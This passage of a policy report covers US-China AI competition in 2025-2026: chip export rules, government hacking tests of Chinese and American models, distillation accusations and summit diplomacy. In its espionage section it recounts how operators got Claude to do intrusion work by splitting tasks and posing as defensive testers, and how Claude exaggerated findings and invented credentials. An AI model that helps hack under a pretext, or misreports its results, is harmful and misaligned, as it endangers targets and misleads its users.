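Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested its hacking ability, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. In 41 software tasks, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest models,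 but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and its designers had built in a path to the end, so this shows a threat to small, badly protected organisations rather than to well-defended ones.

In 2025, Lutnick warned that American users might rely on a weak product. By mid-2026, Washington also had to worry about Chinese models that were good enough to help attackers and that nobody could recall. This part of the "Chinese threat" is also a risk both governments share, because a criminal could use GLM-5.2 against a factory in Shenzhen as easily as one in Ohio.

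### An espionage campaign run on an American model

The most detailed public account of Chinese hackers using AI involves an American model, Anthropic's Claude. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September, and it judged "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

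According to Anthropic, the operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Claude then looked for weaknesses, collected login details and sorted stolen information by likely value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. The operators broke into only a small number of the targets. Anthropic closed their accounts, warned the victims it could identify and told the authorities.

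Security researchers doubted Anthropic's report, partly because the company didn't publish the technical traces, such as internet addresses and samples of malicious code, that defenders normally use to check such a report and look for the same intruders in their own networks. Outsiders therefore couldn't test the attribution to China. Some researchers doubted that Claude could do so much unaided, and others said the group had mostly automated familiar tools. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that Anthropic was frightening people to win regulation that would hurt open models.

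The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is also hard to interpret. If software makes 900 routine checks and a person makes 100 decisions about whom to attack and what to steal, the software has done 90 per cent of the actions but perhaps not most of the important ones. Anthropic's account of how the attackers used Claude is quite credible. The company could see the conversations, and it reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up login details that didn't work, which a company that was only advertising its product would probably have left out. However, its attribution to the Chinese state rests on evidence it did not publish.

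Beijing denied involvement. Chinese officials said China opposes hacking and fights it under its own laws, their usual response to such accusations.

No American agency publicly confirmed Anthropic's attribution that autumn, though a House committee called the company to testify. Earlier, in August 2025, agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries had named three Chinese companies that they said had helped Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that had broken into American telephone networks. Their finding included technical details but didn't say that AI had carried out the attacks.

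If Anthropic is right, chip controls would not have stopped GTG-1002, because the group needed accounts with an American company rather than Chinese data centres. The main defence was the company's ability to detect the group and cut off its access.

### The H20, restricted and then released

Nvidia had designed the H20 for China after the Biden administration tightened the chip rules in October 2023. It calculates slowly but has fast memory. Its peak speed is 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its processing score under the 2023 rule is:

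148 × 16 = 2,368

That is less than half the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia had again stayed just under a limit, this time the 2,400 at which the rule's middle category began, so exporters didn't have to notify BIS.

The H20's low score makes it a poor chip for training, but it is good for running a finished model. To produce each word of an answer, a chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, and it often spends longer fetching than calculating. Models like R1 produce thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, which made fast memory more valuable. The two congressmen had asked the White House to look at chips for this kind of work as well as for training.

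On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China (NVIDIA, 2025). The requirement covered chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, which the 2023 rule had not used to identify restricted chips. Officials said they were worried that China would put the chips in a supercomputer. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the requirement took effect, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders that it no longer expected to use.

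The administration changed its mind in July, and Nvidia said officials had promised it licences. Fortune (2025) links the reversal to the truce in the trade war. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the H20 had been leverage in the tariff talks, in which Washington also wanted China to resume exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many weapons. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling these chips in China.

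American officials refused to discuss chip controls in Geneva in 2024, when China might have offered promises about AI safety in return. A year later, their successors eased a control as part of a trade deal. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that the controls were negotiable, and that Washington would rather trade them for minerals than for safety norms.

Lutnick said on television in July that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", and that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a backdoor, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. China's complaint closely resembled the American one about DeepSeek, since each government suspected the other of hiding something in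 a product that its own companies wanted.

### What Busan left out

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, their first meeting since Trump's return to office. They settled a trade dispute that had worsened sharply that autumn. On 29 September, BIS had extended its blacklist of foreign companies to cover any firm at least half owned by companies on the list. On 9 October, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, with case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses. In Busan the two governments agreed to suspend these measures for a year. The United States also cut its tariffs, and China promised to buy more soybeans.

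This gave the AI industry some relief, because it maintained the supply of the materials and reopened a gap in the blacklist. But the two leaders announced no agreement on AI safety, military AI or restarting the talks that lapsed after Geneva. The White House fact sheet doesn't mention AI. The Chinese readout listed AI among several fields with good prospects for cooperation, along with fighting telephone fraud and infectious disease. The Americans did not repeat the point, so it is better evidence of Beijing's interest than of a common plan.

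Trump and Xi didn't settle chip sales either. Trump told reporters that they had discussed chips, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, and that China would talk to Nvidia. A few days later he said he would keep the most advanced chips for the United States.

### Permission to sell the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip from the generation before Blackwell. The government would take 25 per cent, and the same terms would apply to AMD's MI325X, according to JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January.

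The H200 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its processing score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It has the same computing power as the H100 but more memory.

| | H20 | H200 | 2023 threshold | Ceiling in the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing score | 2,368 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | 21,000 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | 5.92, for chips scoring at least 1,600 | None |
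| Memory speed (GB/s) | 4,000 | 4,800 | None | 6,500 |

The H200's score is more than three times the 2023 licensing threshold and nearly seven times the H20's. The MI325X scores about 20,900, which suggests that BIS set its new ceiling to fit the two products Trump had named. The old threshold is still in the rules and exporters still need a licence, but BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming it will refuse.

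The conditions are fairly demanding on paper. The seller has to show that Chinese orders won't leave American customers short and that the buyer screens its own customers, according to BIS (2026). The seller must also certify that the chips won't serve military purposes. A company's sales to China can't exceed half of what it supplies to the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Updates License Review For Advanced Computing* (2026). Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) reports that BIS still refuses by default to let chips already abroad go to China.

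An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export. Officials present this as a check on performance and security, but it also lets the government charge its 25 per cent as an import tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Nvidia's H200 chips are made in Taiwan and so must enter the United States for testing.

The cap is generous compared with what the Biden administration had planned for friendlier countries. Under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, India would have had a basic allowance of about 50,000 chips of this class over three years. If Nvidia supplied a million H200s to American customers, the new rule would let it seek licences to sell 500,000 to China.

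### Whether selling chips makes America safer

Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and Trump talked about jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The security argument for sales is that they would keep China dependent on American chips. Most AI developers write their programs with Nvidia's software, and moving to other chips takes time and money. If Chinese developers stayed with Nvidia, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would earn less and have fewer customers to help them find faults. Nvidia would have more to spend on its next design, and Washington could later threaten to cut off China's supply. In June 2025, Nvidia complained that the controls had left the Chinese market to "competitors such as Huawei".

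Opponents answer that China will use the H200 to catch up while it builds replacements. If a Chinese developer had 100,000 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, would take about 195 days on H20s and 29 days on H200s. The developer would probably use the time saved to run more experiments or train a larger model. The faster training matters because the American lead that CAISI measured was only months.

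Supporters and opponents of selling American chips to China disagree mostly about whether the sales would lead China to slow its own chip programme. I find little in Beijing's conduct to suggest that they would.

China has funded a domestic chip industry for more than a decade, whether American controls were loose or tight. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said in December that China was "rejecting" the H200. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted his remark when BIS published its rule. Chinese officials apparently accept the American theory that buying the chips would make China dependent, so they don't want many of them.

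The other objection is military use. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick about documents that Nvidia had given to Congress. According to *Moolenaar* (2026), the documents show that Nvidia's engineers gave DeepSeek extensive technical help, and that the Chinese military later used DeepSeek's models. Nvidia described its help as a way to improve its own products, and Moolenaar doesn't claim that the company knew of any military use. But the case exposes a weakness in the new certificates. A buyer can truthfully promise that the military won't use its chips, then train a model on them and publish the weights, which the military can then download. Moolenaar wanted Commerce to enforce the rule strictly even if that stopped H200 exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that month to let Congress block such sales,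 as it can with arms sales.

Neither side's prediction has been tested much. Congress heard in July 2026 that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", six months after BIS began allowing them. Sales that small can't have made Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, and they can't explain GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Chinese companies presumably trained those models mostly on chips they already had, on Chinese chips, or on American chips rented abroad, a practice the H200 rule did not prevent.

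## The accusation that Chinese firms copy American models, 2026

American officials also said that Chinese models were good because Chinese companies trained them on the answers of American models. The House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of this in April 2025, and a year later the White House accused Chinese developers in general.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation uses a strong model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. Suppose a developer wants the student to get better at questions about time. It sends the teacher thousands of questions like "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey?" The teacher generates a worked answer: 14:40 to 17:00 is 2 hours 20 minutes, and another 5 minutes makes 2 hours 25. The developer throws out the wrong answers and trains the student on the rest.

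The student then reads each question and tries to predict the teacher's answer one word at a time. If the student gives the teacher's actual next word a probability of p, its error on that word is:

error = −ln(p)

The error is 2.3 if the student gave the right word a 10 per cent chance, and about 0.1 if it gave it a 90 per cent chance. Training software adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the average error. After enough examples, the student starts to work through unfamiliar questions much as the teacher would. Because the student never needs the teacher's parameters, a company can lose some of its advantage this way even if it guards them perfectly.

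Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a project like this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters reported these details in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times), an investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Developers can also use a teacher model to clean their training data or grade the student's attempts at hard problems.

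Much distillation is ordinary. Developers distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for making custom versions of its models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using the models' answers to build competing ones.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls distillation adversarial when someone extracts a model's abilities at scale, through unauthorised access, for a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction. The last condition depends on nationality, so an American start-up that did the same thing to OpenAI would break the same terms of service but wouldn't be "adversarial". The definition also doesn't specify how many answers count as "at scale", and 5,000 is very few by industrial standards.

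### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

According to The Next Web, OpenAI accused DeepSeek in February 2026 of distilling OpenAI's models. On 23 February, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

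Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research group, estimated that these exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the pieces of words that models process. If the exchanges were of similar length at all three companies, they divide up roughly like this:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Share | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | 1.4 to 3.6 billion |
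| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | 31 to 82 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | 118 to 314 billion |

CNAS compares the total with the data that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. It says that even if the extracted text were divided among the three companies, each share would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude". An equal division would give each company 8 to 21 times as much, which is about one order of magnitude. But the division was very unequal. DeepSeek's share was probably smaller than R1's dataset, so the comparison works only for MiniMax and Moonshot.

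A small amount of data can still be valuable. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers and to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

Anthropic attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new version of Claude came out, Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch that quickly, but probably would not be sending millions of requests aimed at the same few skills.

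### What outsiders can check

Anthropic published totals and descriptions but not the records behind them, so outsiders can't confirm who controlled the accounts, just as they couldn't confirm Anthropic's attribution of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign to China. Chinese academic papers show that researchers have trained Chinese models on answers from American models, but not that DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax did so on the scale Anthropic described.

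How much the Chinese models gained is even harder to establish. A proper experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the American answers. CNAS points out that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the companies have. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles, which could result from copying or from companies focusing on programming because they think it will make them more money.

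Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed better evidence in July 2026, when he said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. If he meant patterns that American companies plant in their models' answers, those companies could publish a test for anyone to run on Kimi K3. The evidence is much weaker if he only meant that Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. A model could learn to do that from the many chatbot-written texts on the internet, which a developer can collect without an Anthropic or OpenAI account.

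### From lost customers to national security

The companies had a commercial complaint, which on its own would be a matter for them and their lawyers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worried that imitations would undercut them on price and take their customers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

Anthropic had already added a security argument in its February post, writing that copied models were unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or break into networks, and that the Chinese state could use those models for hacking and surveillance. It also argued that people wrongly took Chinese progress as proof that chip controls had failed, when much of that progress came from American models. Anthropic supports chip controls and competes with these companies, so the argument serves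 its interests. It may still be right, but it should be checked against independent evidence.

The White House adopted most of this argument on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, sent department heads National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). According to LatestLY's *US Flags Industrial-scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms*, he wrote that the government had information that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were engaged in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier systems. The charge is against "entities" and does not mention the Chinese government, but Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) made it a charge against China itself.

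Kratsios accepted that distillation is a legitimate way to make smaller models and that the copies don't match the full performance of the originals. But he said they can look comparable on "select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. This makes them a commercial threat, because many customers will accept a slightly weaker model that is much cheaper.

His claim about safeguards was stronger. He wrote that the campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models" and undo the mechanisms that keep them "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", as quoted by ASIS International. A distilled model trained only on useful answers does learn few of the original's refusals, but a model trained without American help also has none until its developer adds them. Distillation makes a model more capable, and the developer still decides how safe to make it. CAISI's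 results for DeepSeek and Z.ai suggest that Chinese developers differ in how safe they make their models. The safeguards argument also applies to the American open-weight models that the administration, in its Action Plan, had encouraged companies to publish.

The stronger security concern is who uses the extra capability. CNAS cites a Chinese military unit, responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, that worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek. This shows that the military wants Chinese models, but not that those models needed answers from American models to be useful.

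NSTM-4 promises four actions:

1. The government will tell American AI companies what it knows about the campaigns, including the tactics and the actors.
2. It will help companies coordinate their defences.
3. It will work with industry on best practices for detecting and stopping large-scale distillation.
4. It will "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

The first three are defensive, and the fourth commits the government only to considering penalties. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, a think tank that wants a tougher policy, called for specific accountability measures and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

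### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress was considering penalties at the same time. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on 15 April. Its stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed-source American models, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

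The bill mostly orders an investigation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the executive branch would have 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out extraction attacks, who had helped them and whether a government was involved. It would publish the names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", report to Congress and update its findings every year for three years. A committee of officials led by the Commerce Department would then vote on whether to put each company on the Entity List. The President could also freeze a company's property under a 1977 emergency powers law. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) put the cost at $35 million up to 2031, if Congress appropriates the money.

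Just Security favors giving the President discretion over the penalties, because he can bargain with a penalty that he is free to withhold. It also hopes the investigation will show how much each Chinese developer relies on distillation, which is not yet clear from the public record. But a President who wants a trade deal can leave the penalties unused, much as the Trump administration eased its controls on the H20 chip during the tariff talks.

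Critics disliked the bill's definitions. According to 何's report from Taipei, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026), the bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. A company could effectively rewrite the grounds for a federal sanction by editing its website. The critics wanted the law to cover deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to protect safety research and open-source work. They also objected that the government could put a company on the public list largely on the word of its American competitors, and asked for a public summary of the evidence in each case.

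H.R. 8283 had apparently not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In December, congressional leaders agreed to include three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment in the final package. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) names the three, and H.R. 8283 is not among them. In October, members of both parties had proposed a milder bill that would have NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, develop guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

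### Warnings and threats since April

The administration moved faster with diplomacy. On 24 April, the day after NSTM-4, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing three weeks later. Government Executive (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum in June directed the Defense Secretary and the head of the National Security Agency to work with companies to protect their models from theft and copying.

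After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the White House publicly accused a named company over a particular model for the first time. Chip shares had fallen around the world after the launch. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights on 27 July. On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, using an internal platform built for the purpose. Fable was Anthropic's newest public model. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules ban from sale to China, and had used others in Thailand. He published no evidence, as Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) pointed out.

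The same week, on 23 July, Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation crossed the line into theft. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Open source is not open season on American IP." American authorities accused Chinese companies again in September.

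But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no designation had followed by mid-October. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation on 17 November, the department referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's July post. After nearly seven months, the United States had done little beyond making threats to fulfil the fourth promise in NSTM-4.

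### How Beijing and Chinese scholars answered

In Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. In public, Beijing has rejected similar accusations and credited China's progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation.

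That answer is more flexible than a plain denial, and the two governments agree on more than their public statements suggest. Washington accepts that some distillation is legitimate and Beijing accepts that some might be theft, but they disagree about where the boundary lies. Chinese developers seem unsure too, since some have asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their answers.

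Beijing encourages distillation in general. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports the technique as a way to put small, cheap models into factories. The plan includes no instruction to use American models as teachers, but a company that follows it will want the best teacher model it can find.

Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that Washington has turned a technical dispute into another round of technology controls. They think the real cause is American unease about China's advances, especially in open models. The timing gives them some support, because Kratsios named Moonshot a week after it released K3, a model that frightened investors. But Anthropic had accused the same company in February, long before K3 was released, so the launch can't have been the only reason for the charge.

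### Whether it is theft in law

Distillation itself isn't illegal, and "theft" is a poor description of most of it. American copyright law generally doesn't protect text that a model writes without a human author. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner keeps secret, and a chatbot's answers go to anyone who pays. Trade secret law also expressly permits reverse engineering.

The companies have a better case about how the answers were obtained. Trade secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so lying to obtain a model's hidden reasoning might count as improper. Opening accounts under false identities could be fraud. Breaking a company's terms is also a breach of contract, though an American company would struggle to collect damages in China. The main federal hacking law is less certain to apply, because the Supreme Court read it narrowly in 2021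 and a breach of terms alone may not violate it.

Anthropic has faced a similar accusation itself. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training Claude on books was lawful fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. By the same reasoning, the Chinese companies are more legally vulnerable for how they got Claude's answers than for training on them. Bessent's phrase "cross the line into IP theft" also implies that distillation is not always theft.

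### How much of Chinese progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in having its explanation believed.

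CNAS argues that the amount Chinese companies spend on distillation is evidence that it works. Their market is brutally competitive, and spending so much would be a "remarkable strategic error" if it didn't help. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but companies will pay for a modest improvement too. The Shanghai Jiao Tong paper also cautioned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

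Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is a useful test of the strongest claim. Some experts doubted that Fable could be the main source of its abilities because Anthropic had released Fable only shortly before. Moonshot attributed the gains to a new architecture and denied that they came from distillation. The short interval makes it very unlikely that Fable shaped K3's pretraining, the long first stage of training, but Fable could still have influenced post-training, the shorter stage in which a developer sharpens skills like programming. If Moonshot had GB300 chips, as Kratsios said, they may also explain part of K3's quality.

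Distillation probably gives Chinese developers a real advantage in the skills they target and lets them follow new American models more quickly. It probably doesn't explain their ability to train very large models.

### Whether penalties would work

Commerce has already tried the Entity List against Z.ai, which it added under the company's other name, Zhipu, in January 2025 for allegedly helping the Chinese military. The company nonetheless released GLM-5.2 seventeen months later, the strongest open-weight model CAISI had seen. A listing may add little, because Chinese developers already need a licence for the best chips and can't buy access to Claude.

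Freezing a company's property would do more damage, because it would interfere with payments and hosting abroad. It would also hurt American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, as Just Security acknowledges. It would not erase what a company had already learned. Once Moonshot publishes a model, every other Chinese developer can distil it legally and for free.

The companies' own defences may have had more effect so far. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai missed a planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Washington had also just restricted Chinese access to overseas data centres, which could delay the model further.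 Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that same week. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the safeguards to slow intermediate releases in the near term, while limits on remote computing would do more to hold back flagship models, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

American companies could probably defend themselves better if they shared more information with each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to do so by April, but their lawyers worried that cooperation between competitors might break antitrust law. Just Security recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission state that sharing limited information about distillation is lawful, as they did for information about cybersecurity threats in 2014.

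## The Beijing summit and the return of AI talks, May to August 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, three weeks after the White House had accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to the Chinese government, they agreed to start government talks on AI, which the two countries had not held since their only session in Geneva in 2024. The White House left this agreement out of its published list of results.

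### Two accounts of one summit

The two governments described the political result in almost the same words. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. presidents agree on new vision for bilateral ties* (2026) reported on the first day that the leaders wanted a "constructive bilateral relationship of strategic stability", which Xi said would guide relations for three years and beyond. The White House's version, in its fact sheet of 17 May, added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", words that Trump usually applies to trade.

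The rest of the fact sheet is mostly about commerce. It lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year of farm goods, renewed access for American beef and a Chinese promise to address shortages of rare earths, and it has short passages on Iran and North Korea. It doesn't mention AI. Fortune (2026) pointed out that it also omits tariffs, although China's Commerce Ministry had said a day earlier that both countries would cut some of them. A week after the visit, Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) found that each side was still largely keeping to its own interpretation of the deals.

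China announced the AI talks on 19 May, in reply to a question from the state broadcaster CCTV at a Foreign Ministry briefing. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). He gave no date or agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said the two countries would talk, so The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) treated Guo's answer as confirmation. The leaders therefore almost certainly agreed to hold talks, but it's less clear that they agreed on what the talks were for.

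Bessent gave the fullest American account in a CNBC interview, which appears in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. He said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. Trump sounded less sure when he told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails. He said it was "a little hard" to agree on them while the two countries were competing, but added a few sentences later that "we want to have some guardrails."

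Guo spoke of promoting AI development as well as improving its governance, and Beijing uses the word "development" when it argues that Washington should stop withholding technology. Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from criminals is also awkward for both governments, because it would mean restricting open-weight releases. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, and the Trump administration's Action Plan encourages American companies to publish theirs.

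It is odd that the fact sheet doesn't mention the AI talks, because the Americans seem to have wanted them at least as much as the Chinese did. According to Fudan University, administration sources told reporters before the summit that Trump's diplomatic team hoped to use it to set up a formal AI channel and avoid accidental conflict. China's Foreign Ministry said only that the two sides were in touch about the visit. The White House probably wrote the fact sheet to show what Trump had won for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", as its title puts it, and a conversation about shared dangers doesn't fit that purpose. The White House may also have had little to report. The fact sheet announces a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment and describes the role of each, whereas the AI dialogue had no agreed name or schedule.

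### How Mythos changed the argument in Washington

Fifteen months before the Beijing summit, Vice President Vance had told governments in Paris that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. American models had since become much better at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws (zero-days), including some in every major operating system. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

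The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview that month on exercises in which a model has to break into deliberately flawed software and retrieve hidden text to prove that it got in. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of the tasks that the institute rated as expert level. No model had been able to complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

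Long attacks are a demanding test because one failure can end them. If every step were equally hard, a model would finish three attempts in ten by succeeding at about 96 per cent of steps:

0.963³² ≈ 0.3

At 99 per cent reliability it would finish about seven in ten. A small gain in reliability can therefore let a model that usually gets stuck complete most of its attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, as in the later test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3's average of 17 steps suggests that by July a Chinese model was about as good at this kind of attack as the best American model before Mythos.

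Bessent called Mythos a "step function jump" and expected OpenAI and Google to make similar jumps within months. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". His first AI order, in January 2025, did not contain the word "risk". In its summary of the new order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned more bluntly that advanced models can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help.

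The order directed the National Security Agency to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners got it early. Treasury was to form a clearinghouse for companies and agencies to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, which gave Bessent a domestic role in AI security as well as his diplomatic one. The testing arrangement was voluntary, and Trump stated in the order that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The order did not mention loss of control or talks with other governments.

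Beijing's view of Mythos also changed. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They later worried that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication. Washington, by contrast, mostly fears that others will get the tools.

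### The order to cut off foreign users

Ten days after Trump ruled out using his order to license models, the Commerce Department used export law to require licences for two models.

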